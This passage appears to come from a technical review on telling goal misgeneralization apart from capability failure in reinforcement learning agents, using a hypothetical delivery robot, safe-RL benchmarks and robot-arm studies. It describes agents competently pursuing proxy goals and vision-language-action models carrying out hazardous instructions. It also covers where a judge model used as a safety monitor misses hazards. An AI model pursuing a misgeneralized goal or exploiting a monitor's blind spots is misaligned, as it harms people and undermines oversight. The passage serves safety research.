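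Following the anti-expert is goal misgeneralization, and getting stuck is a capability failure. The first did more damage. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, while the one that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that a skilled agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Those accidents may still be serious if the agent is a robot near people.

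### Two conditions that aren't enough

Langosco and colleagues think that two conditions are necessary for a wrong goal to emerge:

- Training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions, which fall apart in a new environment.
- There must be a proxy goal that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new setting. An agent that did well in training must have been pursuing something that earned reward there.

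Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real problems need varied training and most complex environments contain proxies. But they don't guarantee that the agent learns the proxy. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent still had its skills, and "go right" still led to the coin in at least 98% of levels, yet the agent mostly learned to go for the coin. In another maze, where the goal was a piece of cheese, it was much harder to stop the agent from relying on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

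The inductive bias of the network and the training method determines whether the agent learns the intended goal or a proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or that come up more often than the real reward. Keys come up often because the agent needs one for every chest, and chests were plentiful in training. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

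*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the ambiguity formally. Suppose two objectives have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, but the best policies for one score very badly on the other in some new situation. Then there is an agent that is fully competent, looks perfect in training and pursues the wrong objective in the new situation. The proof shows only that training might produce such an agent. The experiments show that agents can learn a wrong goal even when the objectives don't match this exactly in training. In Monster Gridworld, the agent ate some apples and never earned anything for picking up a shield, so training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but the agent still learned a partly wrong one.

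Researchers want to predict the outcome from the training process. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this by testing agents from each of more than 100 training procedures in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Other researchers try to change the outcome, for instance with the training objective proposed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

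### Agents that have the right cost and still fail

Research on goal misgeneralization mostly treats capability failure as something to rule out. Evidence about capability failure comes mainly from tests of safe reinforcement learning instead, in which the agent receives the true cost throughout training. If such an agent breaks its constraint, a missing penalty can't be the reason.

*CRAX* tests seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Every agent trains ten times with different random seeds, for 500 million steps each time. A method counts as safe on a task if its final policies average a cost below 25 per episode.

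| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks safe, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty weight λ to keep cost at the budget | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts λ more responsively | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost while limiting each policy update | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty step by step after violations | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
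| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

These counts make some methods look worse than they are. CRPO failed five tasks at level 3, but four of those failures were narrow, with costs between 25.0 and 25.9. PPOCost did badly at the higher levels, but it had no budget to meet. Its violations may have gained more reward than they lost in penalties, as with the delivery robot that would cross glass to avoid a very long detour. Other failures were much larger. In an easy task that involves pushing a block past hazards, PPOSauté had a cost of 244, more than the 228 of an agent that ignored cost.

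The counts also leave out another kind of failure, because an agent can stay within budget by achieving very little. PPOLag was the safest method overall, but at the hardest level of the pushing task it earned a reward of only 5.8, at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned 40.8 at a cost of 24.3. A higher reward was therefore possible within the budget, and PPOLag's poor result must reflect what it failed to learn.

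A change to the clip, a training setting that limits how much each update can change the policy, supports this reading. At the easiest level of the pushing task, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost stayed just under 25. The reward function, cost function and budget did not change, so the agent got better at the same task.

### When the situation is new

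The CRAX agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so they show a lack of skill without any distribution shift. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests agents under such a shift. These agents recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with diabetes. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, an agent trained on one patient and then treated nine others, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. The agent could not observe those differences directly.

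The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. On average, seven of the eight methods met both targets for the training patients and missed both for new patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. CUP, the best of them in training, fell from 89.4% to 77.7%. The eighth method, PCPO, reached only 36.7% even in training, so it never learned to control glucose well.

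These look like capability failures, since healthy glucose means the same thing for every patient and the agents had learned to maintain it in one body. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports another case, in which robots trained in groups of three had to work in larger groups on a map of the same size. All the comparison methods became unsafe and often broke down, while the paper's own method remained safe, so safety was still possible despite the crowding.

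### Perception, prediction and control

"Lack of skill" covers several shortcomings. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may not suit the cup, or the movement may come too late. In all three cases, the cup stays on the table. More generally, an agent may fail to perceive its situation, predict what will happen next, or carry out the right movement. Experiments can partly separate these failures by changing one of these abilities while keeping the objective the same.

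**Perception.** In most of its tests, *CRAX* supplies agents with readings of their own movement and of nearby objects. In one experiment, the agents had to learn from 64 × 64 pixel images instead. On three easy navigation tasks, every method earned less reward with a camera mounted on the agent, and less still with a camera that viewed it from outside. Images also made it harder to stay within the cost budget. On the other five tasks nothing worked from images, not even a method that ignored cost. The world and the objective had not changed, so the difficulty lay in extracting the relevant facts from the picture. (Some of it may have been a shortage of practice, as the image-based agents had to learn to see as well as to act.)

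Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, by contrast, made perception easier. Their agents play tasks in the video game Doom through a first-person camera. When every object was coloured by type, an agent that had to collect weapons without overloading itself earned 21% more reward at a similar safety cost. In another task, the agent climbs down into a cave and long falls reduce its health. Giving it the distance to each point in the image raised reward by 34%. This second agent ignored safety costs, so its result reflects skill at the task, not safety.

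**Prediction.** An agent may see everything correctly and still misjudge what comes next. In another of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the agent stands still and fires rockets at distant, fast-moving enemies while trying not to hit neutral bystanders, so it has to judge where everyone will be when the rocket lands. PPOPID earned a reward of 11.5 when trained only on the hardest level and 15.3 when it spent the same total number of steps moving up through the three levels. Its safety cost, the penalty for hitting bystanders, was about the same. Practicing on easier levels first improved the agent's skill, though this doesn't prove that it got better at predicting.

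The diabetes study has more direct evidence. Kwon and colleagues added a "shield", a program that forecasts a patient's glucose under each of the agent's likely recommendations and makes the dangerous ones less likely. The forecasts adapt to the patient's recent data, and the policy needs no retraining. The shield raised PPOLag's time in range by 14.2 percentage points, to 93.0%, for patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, and by 8.1 points for type 1 patients. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse, because a large correction for high glucose could push glucose too low, which led to extra meals and another rise. It seems that the agents mainly lacked a forecast of how the particular patient would respond, and that extra caution could not replace it. Part of the benefit may still come from an emergency rule in the shield, which gives carbohydrates whenever glucose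 drops below 60 mg/dL and needs no forecast. The shield also could not make up for a policy with no useful recommendations to choose from, such as PCPO, whose time in range never rose above about 45%.

Agents can also mispredict their own future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) studies agents that receive the correct cost at each step but underestimate the total still to come. Adding a memory-based cost signal made the estimates more accurate, and the agents then kept to their constraints better. When safety depends on forecasting what other people will do, those forecasts can also go out of date. *When Environments Shift* (2026) points out that a guarantee based on past trajectories may no longer hold after traffic density, visibility or social norms change.

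**Control.** Sometimes an agent fails because the movement itself is difficult. One *CRAX* task asks a six-legged robot to walk without letting certain feet touch the ground. Nothing else in the scene moves, and the robot has readings of its own joints. At level 2, with three feet off limits, P3O walked well enough to earn a reward of 13.6 at a cost of 14.5. FOCOPS earned 0.1 and CRPO 0.2, both at a cost of about 1. They avoided the forbidden contacts but never learned to walk without them. At level 3, with four feet off limits, every method that stayed within budget earned roughly zero reward. Because none succeeded, we can't tell whether the agents lacked skill or the task is impossible.

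A capability failure can even look like a wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* deals with agents that propose their own targets and estimate which ones they can reach. Making that estimate is a skill, and an agent that gets it wrong may confidently pursue a bad target. If a delivery robot misjudged the route, concluded that it could not reach the parcel's room and went to the blue door as the next best option, a passer-by could not tell it from B.

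## How can tests show which failure has occurred?

An engineer who finds a delivery robot standing in a puddle of acid can't tell from its position alone which failure occurred. The robot's cost function may have no penalty for acid. The robot may have learned to head for shiny floor because the parcels in training always lay on polished tiles. Or it may have tried to go around the puddle and skidded.

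Repeated accidents can help distinguish a missing penalty from clumsiness, but not from a wrongly generalized goal. Suppose a robot with no penalty for acid would enter the puddle on 95% of trips past it, and a clumsy robot would skid into it on 40%. One accident is then only about 2.4 times (0.95/0.40) as probable under the missing penalty as under clumsiness, but ten accidents in ten trips are about 5,700 times as probable. A robot that heads for shiny floor would also enter the acid nearly every time, so no number of identical trips would rule out that explanation. The engineer has to change something, for instance by laying some dry polished tiles away from the route. Training records have the same limit. The proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* implies that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training, only a situation outside training can distinguish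 them.

A wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix that makes the failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of the reward. Improving the world model should reduce failures of skill. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better world model helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

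An engineer who knows the true costs can start with a calculation. An agent's *regret* is how much less it achieves than the best possible policy would, measured by a stated objective:

regret(π) = max over π′ of V(π′) − V(π)

Here V is the average total score under that objective. Agent A, which crossed the acid, has a regret of 9.4 − 9.4 = 0 under its learned objective and 9.0 − (−10.6) = 19.6 under the true one. This pattern suggests a fault in the objective. Agent C, which slid into the glass, has a regret of 9.0 − 4.0 = 5.0 under both objectives. Agent B, which went to the blue door, has a regret of 10.0 under both if the parcel was also 10 steps away. Regret therefore distinguishes A from the other two but can't separate B from C.

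Four tests can help refine the diagnosis. One moves the suspected proxy and another moves the hazard, and researchers have published versions of both. The third supplies the true cost function and the fourth tunes the agent briefly. These last two follow from the definitions of the failures.

### Give the agent the true cost function

If a missing penalty caused the harm, supplying the penalty should prevent it. This is simple to test in an agent that plans by scoring possible routes, because the agent would take the detour as soon as it had the correct penalty.

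A policy network that doesn't consult the cost function when it acts has to train again somewhere with acid, or it will never incur the new penalty. But practice in the new building could also fix B, which would find parcels away from the blue door, and C, which would get used to wet floors. The engineer should therefore train two copies of the agent there for equally long, one with the true cost function and one with the old one, and compare them. A's old-cost copy would still cross the acid. B's copies should behave alike, and so should C's, because their cost functions were already correct.

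Chirra and colleagues made a similar comparison with the robot Doggo, although they wanted to measure transfer and not to explain an accident.

Somebody has to know that acid is harmful before running this test, so it can't be used to discover hazards. It can also point to the wrong cause if the robot's camera can't tell acid from water. The robot would then keep crossing the acid even with the correct penalty, and this might be mistaken for poor steering.

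### Move the suspected proxy

To tell whether B is pursuing the blue door or the parcel, the engineer needs a *distinguishing situation*, in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues used such situations in their coin and cheese experiments.

If the engineer moves only the parcel and B still drives to its usual spot, B could be heading for the blue door, that corner of the building, or the end of the corridor. The engineer has to move the door as well and see whether B follows it. The passable wall in CoinRun similarly separated "go right" from "reach the wall". To test each rival explanation, someone has to think of a situation that distinguishes it from the others.

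The test also needs to check the agent's skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* divides the levels an agent meets in use into those that distinguish the two goals and those that don't. B should do badly only when the parcel is away from the door, while C should do badly on wet floors wherever the parcel is. Langosco and colleagues similarly kept separate counts of agents that died or got stuck on training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and agents that ran past the coin on levels where its position was random.

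They also moved the starting point in their small grid world, which exposed the agent that had memorized one path. An engineer who moved only the goal might have mistaken that agent for one with a fixed destination.

Inspecting the network instead of the behaviour can also mislead. The CoinRun critic's estimates would have wrongly suggested that the agent's goal was to stop at the wall.

### Move the hazard

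*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, contains an early version of this test. An agent learns to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. In the test environment, which it has never seen, the edges of the lake are further up or down.

For the delivery robots, the engineer would put acid across A's usual route and glass across B's and C's. A should drive straight through the acid, as if the floor were clean. B should go around the glass on its way to the wrong destination. C should choose a route around the glass, but may still slide into it.

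A test that moves the lava only a little can't show whether an agent reacts to it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes two ways to pass the lava test. An agent can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can always take the route that was farthest from the lava in training. An agent that always takes that route will pass if the lava lake moves a little, but it would fail if the lava lay across its path.

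If an agent keeps to the same path when testers add a hazard, it may not see the hazard, or it may see it and have no reason to avoid it. An agent that does change its path might avoid anything unfamiliar, which testers can check by putting a harmless carpet in the same spot.

Test results can be hard to interpret. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, which people can read as if-then rules. One agent learned to get past lava to a goal in the top right corner, with both always in the same place. Its rules suggested that it had not learned the general task, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved.

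The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, as does *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that covers the same case. But getting stuck looks more like a capability failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent did not competently pursue anything. After retraining with the goal and lava in random positions, the agent avoided the lava and found the goal. This result doesn't show which failure occurred, because varied training could fix either a wrong goal or a memorized path.

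### Tune the agent briefly

Shah and colleagues define an agent as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do it. This suggests testing the agent by giving it a little extra training and seeing whether the missing behaviour appears.

B should soon learn to fetch parcels from other rooms, since it can already drive and avoid obstacles. C should keep skidding, because it hasn't yet learned to keep control on a wet floor. A should keep crossing acid if the tuning uses the old cost function, but if each crossing carries a penalty of 20, it should quickly learn to go around acid as it already goes around glass. Brief tuning with correct feedback can therefore separate C from the other two, but not A from B.

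Since that definition sets no threshold, engineers should report the ratio of tuning steps to the steps needed to train from scratch. A ratio of 1% suggests that the robot already had the skill, 60% suggests that it didn't, and 15% is ambiguous. Tuning can also teach a narrow habit, such as avoiding one puddle, so engineers should then test the robot on new puddles.

A successful repair may not show which failure occurred. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that, for agents that set their own targets, better judgement of which targets are reachable reduces both kinds of failure. An agent repaired this way would improve regardless of which failure it had.

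### Predicted results for the three robots

| Test | A: no penalty for acid | B: heads for the blue door | C: can't handle wet floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one copy with the true cost function and one with the old | The true-cost copy avoids acid and the old-cost copy crosses it | No difference between the copies | No difference between the copies |
| Move the blue door away from the parcel | Goes to the parcel | Follows the door | Heads for the parcel |
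| Put the hazard on the usual route | Drives through the acid | Goes around the glass to the door | Tries to go around the glass, but may slide into it |
| Tune briefly with correct feedback | Soon avoids acid | Soon fetches the parcel | Still skids |

These predictions assume that each robot has exactly one fault. A robot with A's cost function and C's wheels would stop choosing the acid route once it had the correct penalty, but it might still skid into the puddle. The engineer would see acid damage before and after the repair and could wrongly conclude that the penalty had made no difference. Recording the route the robot tried to take, as well as where it ended up, would prevent that mistake.

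### When inability looks like safety

The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with caution when it can't do the task. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They added a harmful or harmless reason to ordinary kitchen instructions. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 19 of 20 runs with the plain instruction and none of 560 with an added reason of either kind. It had trained on a single fixed instruction for each task and couldn't cope with the extra sentence. If they had tested only harmful reasons, the model would have appeared to refuse every time.

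*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of control into a benchmark. Each unsafe scene has safe *twins* with the same layout and the same kind of movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the unsafe one, or inserts an object into a harmless slot in one and a power socket in the other. A robot that completes both versions has the skill but fails to hold back when the task is unsafe. The benchmark has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity.

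Whether a run succeeds is a crude measure, because a robot may do everything needed to cause harm and then drop the object. Chen and colleagues therefore record three stages, in order:

- **Attempt:** the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object or place.
- **Commit:** the gripper or the object reaches a position from which the harmful outcome is imminent if the robot carries on, such as directly above a trash bin. The robot doesn't need to be holding anything.
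- **Success:** the simulator registers the task as complete. In an unsafe scene, this means that the harm has happened.

A robot that refuses a harmful task should either never attempt it or approach and then stop before committing. A robot that commits but fails has nearly caused harm. The test still needs a matching safe task, because a robot too clumsy to approach anything would also record no attempts.

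They tuned four models on safe demonstrations only, then compared an early saved version of each with the final one. These are the success rates for inserting an object into an outlet:

| Model | Early, safe | Early, unsafe | Final, safe | Final, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| VLA-Adapter | 8% | 8% | 36% | 36% |
| NORA | 10% | 12% | 39% | 34% |
| π0 | 8% | 2% | 47% | 44% |

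The early models caused little harm because they could do very little. As they improved at the safe task, they improved at the dangerous one by nearly the same amount, even though their training included no unsafe instructions.

The final models show the same pattern across all ten pairs of tasks in the main experiment. Averaging the published rates, with equal weight for each task, gives:

| Final model | Safe: success | Unsafe: attempt | Unsafe: commit | Unsafe: success |
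|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 43% | 13% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 70% | 44% | 22% |
| NORA | 28% | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| π0 | 36% | 80% | 61% | 33% |

For the three stronger models, about half of the unsafe runs that reached the commit stage failed to finish. Counting only successes would make those runs look safe, and it can also rank models wrongly. On the outlet task, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter in the unsafe scene (34% versus 36%), but it committed much more often (62% versus 46%).

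The twins don't always give such a clear answer. When the task was to put an egg in a microwave, NORA committed in 48% of safe runs and only 8% of unsafe ones, and π0 in 35% and 11%. These gaps could reflect some caution, but the unsafe instructions were also unfamiliar, and their objects or wording may have been harder to handle even though the movements matched. Chen and colleagues warn against reading a lower success rate in unsafe scenes as deliberate refusal. A gap as small as 3 percentage points could easily arise by chance, with about 150 safe and 150 unsafe runs per task.

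These models learned by imitating demonstrations and had no learned cost function, so the results are not a direct test of A. As in A, the models have the skill and nothing restrains its use, but models of this kind may already contain the information that sockets are dangerous.

### Why the two mitigations fell short

Chen and colleagues then tried two ways to make the models refrain from acting. One kept the robot's policy unchanged and added a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge. The judge received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned movement. It gave a verdict at the start and about every 20 steps after that. If the verdict was to refuse, the robot held still.

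In a separate test on a fixed set of scenes, the judge flagged 83.3% of unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 13.8% of safe ones when given both text and image. With text alone, it flagged 91.6% of unsafe scenes and 25.0% of safe ones. With the image alone, it flagged only 24.2% and 12.6%, respectively. It seems to have detected danger mostly from the text and used the image to avoid false alarms.

The judge was good at spotting electrical and privacy hazards but missed every property hazard, consistently letting the robot throw a gold ring or an identity card into the trash. This may be because the prompt asked whether the next step could "cause harm", which a model might take to mean injury. The judge was also too cautious about some safe scenes with flames or a baby. A robot that relies on this judge will miss the hazards the judge misses instead of the ones it would miss on its own.

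The other mitigation was to tune the models on equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations. A program generated the refusals by having the robot begin the task, approach the object and return to its resting position before the commit stage. This tuning reduced harm, but it worked poorly where the safe and unsafe twins looked or read alike. The models had apparently learned to react to surface features of the scene or the instruction rather than to the danger. When brief tuning is used as a diagnostic test, a new refusal may therefore depend on a cue that happened to go with danger in the tuning data.

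The researchers also ran π0 on a real robot arm, a Franka Panda, in five families of tasks, each with two safe instructions and one unsafe one. They tested two versions of the model, one tuned only on safe demonstrations and one tuned on refusals as well. Each version ran every instruction 100 times, for a total of 3,000 trials. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was disconnected from the mains and the cigarette was unlit.

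The model tuned only on safe demonstrations carried out hazardous instructions on the real arm as well as in simulation, so the simulator did not cause the problem. An experimenter labelled the videos by outcome, with a separate label for runs in which the arm began the hazardous movement and then stalled. A low rate of completed harm counted as refusal only if the arm also rarely began the movement.

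### Separating a missing feature from random mistakes

Sometimes an engineer has only a record of what the agent did and can't rerun it with the door or the acid moved. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, infer causes from such records. They distinguish between features of the world that the agent can't observe and "execution noise", which covers all other mistakes. (They call the missing features blind spots, a different use of the term from A's case, since A may see the acid perfectly well.)

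Their model assumes that the agent fills in whatever it can't see with a guess, then takes the best action for the world as it imagines it, except for a share η of actions that it picks at random. If b lists the features it can't see and D is the record of its actions, then:

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) × P(η) × product over steps of [sum over s of P(s | true state, b) × π*(a | s, η)]

Here s is a state the agent might believe it is in, a is the action it took, and π* is the best policy with a share η of random actions mixed in. The method works because mistakes caused by a missing feature follow a pattern, unlike those caused by noise.

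The method was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with a single object. The agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it couldn't see colour and assumed that everything was green. It also picked 10% of its actions at random. From 100 recorded actions, the method assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that only colour was missing.

The method did much worse at estimating the agent's noise level. The true level was 10%, but the method inferred 40% as the most likely, the highest value it could choose. The researchers explain that a high noise level allows almost any action, so it can account for the errors too easily. They suggest better starting assumptions about how noisy an agent is likely to be.

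Estimating the noise still helped. When the agent picked 30% of its actions at random, a version of the method that fixed the noise at 1% wrongly attributed the odd actions to extra missing features. The full method, which estimated the noise, identified the correct missing feature.

In a second experiment, people prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where they couldn't tell the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were errors, 7% from confusing salt and sugar and 17% from other causes. The method identified exactly the two missing features about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. It also inferred that people most often mistook the salt for sugar.

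Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that some records can't show whether a feature is missing. When there are many errors, a missing feature and a little noise may fit the record about as well as a lot of noise alone. The method also needs an observer who knows the true state of the world and the best policy, so, like the true-cost test, it can't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of.

The method should pick out delivery robot C, because its skids would look like noise. It would have more trouble with A and B. A acts exactly like a robot that can't see acid and takes it for clean floor. B acts like a robot that can't see the parcel and assumes it is beside the blue door. The method would probably report a missing feature in both cases, and an engineer might respond by fitting a better camera. The camera wouldn't help either robot, because A would still have no penalty for acid and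 B would still head for the door.

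## Do the remedies for wrong goals and weak skills help with unseen hazards?

Researchers have developed several remedies for robots like B, which heads for the blue door, and C, which skids on wet floors. One of these remedies could also keep A out of the acid only if it gives A some information that acid is harmful.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Training in situations that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one can correct the wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun when such situations made up 2% of levels. But these situations may be rare, and designers may not know which ones they are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, studies a way to find them automatically. The paper calls each complete layout of the environment a *level*, for example one building with the parcel and the door in particular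 places.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score over the training levels, and rare levels barely affect that average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the parcel is away from the blue door in 1% of training buildings. A robot that always goes to the door loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop while the robot still always goes to the door.

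The paper's first theorem generalizes the example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use. In each of them, some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls more than C short on the true goal. Let ε be how far from the best average the training may stop. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that passes training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, and satisfies

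V(π; use) < max over π′ of V(π′; use) − βC

where V is the average score on the true goal. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy, and says nothing about how likely that is.

*Minimax regret* training replaces the average with the worst case. It looks for the policy whose largest regret, over all possible mixtures of levels, is as small as possible:

minimize over π: max over Λ of regret(π; Λ)

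Here Λ is a mixture of levels. The second theorem states that if a policy comes within ε of this minimum, then for every mixture Λ, including the one in use,

V(π; Λ) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; Λ) − ε

The proof is short. A policy that observes the whole layout can do the best thing in each level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε everywhere. (If the agent sees only part of the layout, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee weakens by that amount.)

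### How the adversary picks levels

In practice a second program, the *adversary*, searches for levels in which the current policy has high regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced this kind of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later versions. The simpler one repeats three steps:

1. It draws new levels from the training distribution and estimates the policy's regret in each.
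2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. It trains the policy on stored levels and updates their regret, so levels that the agent has mastered drop out.

The other version, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the results that have high regret.

An adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret would keep choosing impossible levels. When the researchers tried this in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, about 80% of the stored levels had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels, and the agents learned almost nothing. Regret avoids this problem because it is 0 on any level where no policy could do better than the agent.

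The experiments used three grid mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse used keys, which were usually scarce, to open chests.

| Maze | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some with fewer |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked with fewer |
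| Keys and chests | About 10% | Worked with fewer if the adversary knew the true best score |

ACCEL did best when a maze-solving program supplied the exact best score for each level. With those scores, it worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Nobody has such a program outside a toy maze, so the adversary has to use the best score the agent has reached so far on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, where agents rarely reached a high score by chance. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) addresses a separate weakness, which is that earlier guarantees applied only if training converged. It gives an algorithm that provably converges under stated conditions and that beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

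When the training distribution had no distinguishing levels, standard ACCEL failed because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. A variant whose edits could do so succeeded. The adversary therefore has to be able to sample or create a distinguishing level. If no such level is available before deployment, the researchers suggest other measures, such as letting the agent ask a mentor.

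Correcting a goal late in training may also fail to remove the old one completely. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to seek an object of one shape and colour, and some then learned to seek a second object. After this second stage, they were still attracted to the first object's features, even when the second object didn't share them. B might likewise keep some attraction to blue doors after learning to fetch parcels.

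### Why the acid has zero regret

Suppose an adversary like this trains robot A, and the level generator produces buildings with acid on the short route. The adversary computes regret from its objective, which includes the learned cost function. By that objective, the acid route's 9.4 is the best available score, so A's regret is 0, although its true regret is 19.6. Regret can't be lower than 0, so the adversary ranks this building below every building where A could still improve. It discards the level, as it would an impossible maze, because A can't do any better by the learned objective.

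A robot that took the detour, perhaps out of habit, would have a learned regret of 0.4. The adversary would then have some reason to select the acid building, and training there would push the robot towards the acid. Minimax regret training could remove a habit that had kept the robot safe by luck.

A simple inequality shows what regret training can and can't control. Let D(π) be the total penalty that the learned cost function leaves out on the routes π takes. The true score is then the learned score minus D(π). If the learned function never charges too much, D is never negative, and the best true score can't exceed the best learned score. It follows that

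true regret(π) ≤ learned regret(π) + D(π)

For A, this gives 19.6 ≤ 0 + 20. Training against an adversary reduces the first term on the right but not the second, because the adversary has no access to D.

The second theorem still holds here, but for the learned objective. It guarantees a policy that scores within ε of the best possible score on that objective in every building, and a policy that drives through the acid meets that guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in the distinguishing levels, which is false in this case. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

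An adversary that can generate a wider range of environments has the same problem. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write the training environments as program code, so they could presumably write a building with an acid spill. But the adversary still searches for environments that lower the agent's score on a given measure, and a spill doesn't lower the score if the measure doesn't account for acid.

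### Adding acid and its penalty

The designers could fix A by putting acid in the training levels and giving it the correct penalty. Both changes are necessary if the policy doesn't use the cost function when it acts.

| Acid in training levels? | Penalty for acid | A's regret for crossing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | No such level | A crosses acid in use |
| No | 20 | No such level | A never incurs the penalty, so it doesn't learn from it |
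| Yes | 0 | 0 | A practises crossing acid |
| Yes | 20 | 19.6 | The adversary selects acid levels and A learns the detour |

The adversary is useful in the last row. If only one building in 10,000 had acid, ordinary training might neglect it, while an adversary could find that building and make the robot train there repeatedly. But the robot learns from the designers' penalty that acid is harmful.

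The penalty doesn't have to be exact to make the detour the better choice. With a penalty of 1, crossing the acid scores 8.4 and has a regret of 0.6, so the detour is still better. However, a policy that satisfies the theorem with ε = 1 could still cross, because a regret of 0.6 is within the tolerance. A penalty that is much too small may therefore not prevent crossing, even though it favours the right route.

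Even with correct penalties, the levels with the highest regret aren't always the most dangerous. A robot that stays parked has a regret of 9.0 and damages nothing, while C's slide into the glass has a regret of only 5.0. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that comparison with the best possible result can't separate disappointing outcomes from harmful ones. They suggest comparing the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. In this example, not deploying the robot scores 0, so A's −10.6 counts as harm but C's 4.0 doesn't, because the delivered parcel outweighs the damage. This measure also needs the true penalties, so it wouldn't reveal the acid either.

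### Regret over several possible costs

An adversary could select the acid building if it considered more than one cost function. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the program averages the regret over all the reward functions it has not ruled out. It then picks the environment where even the best compromise policy has a high average regret, and asks an expert for a demonstration there.

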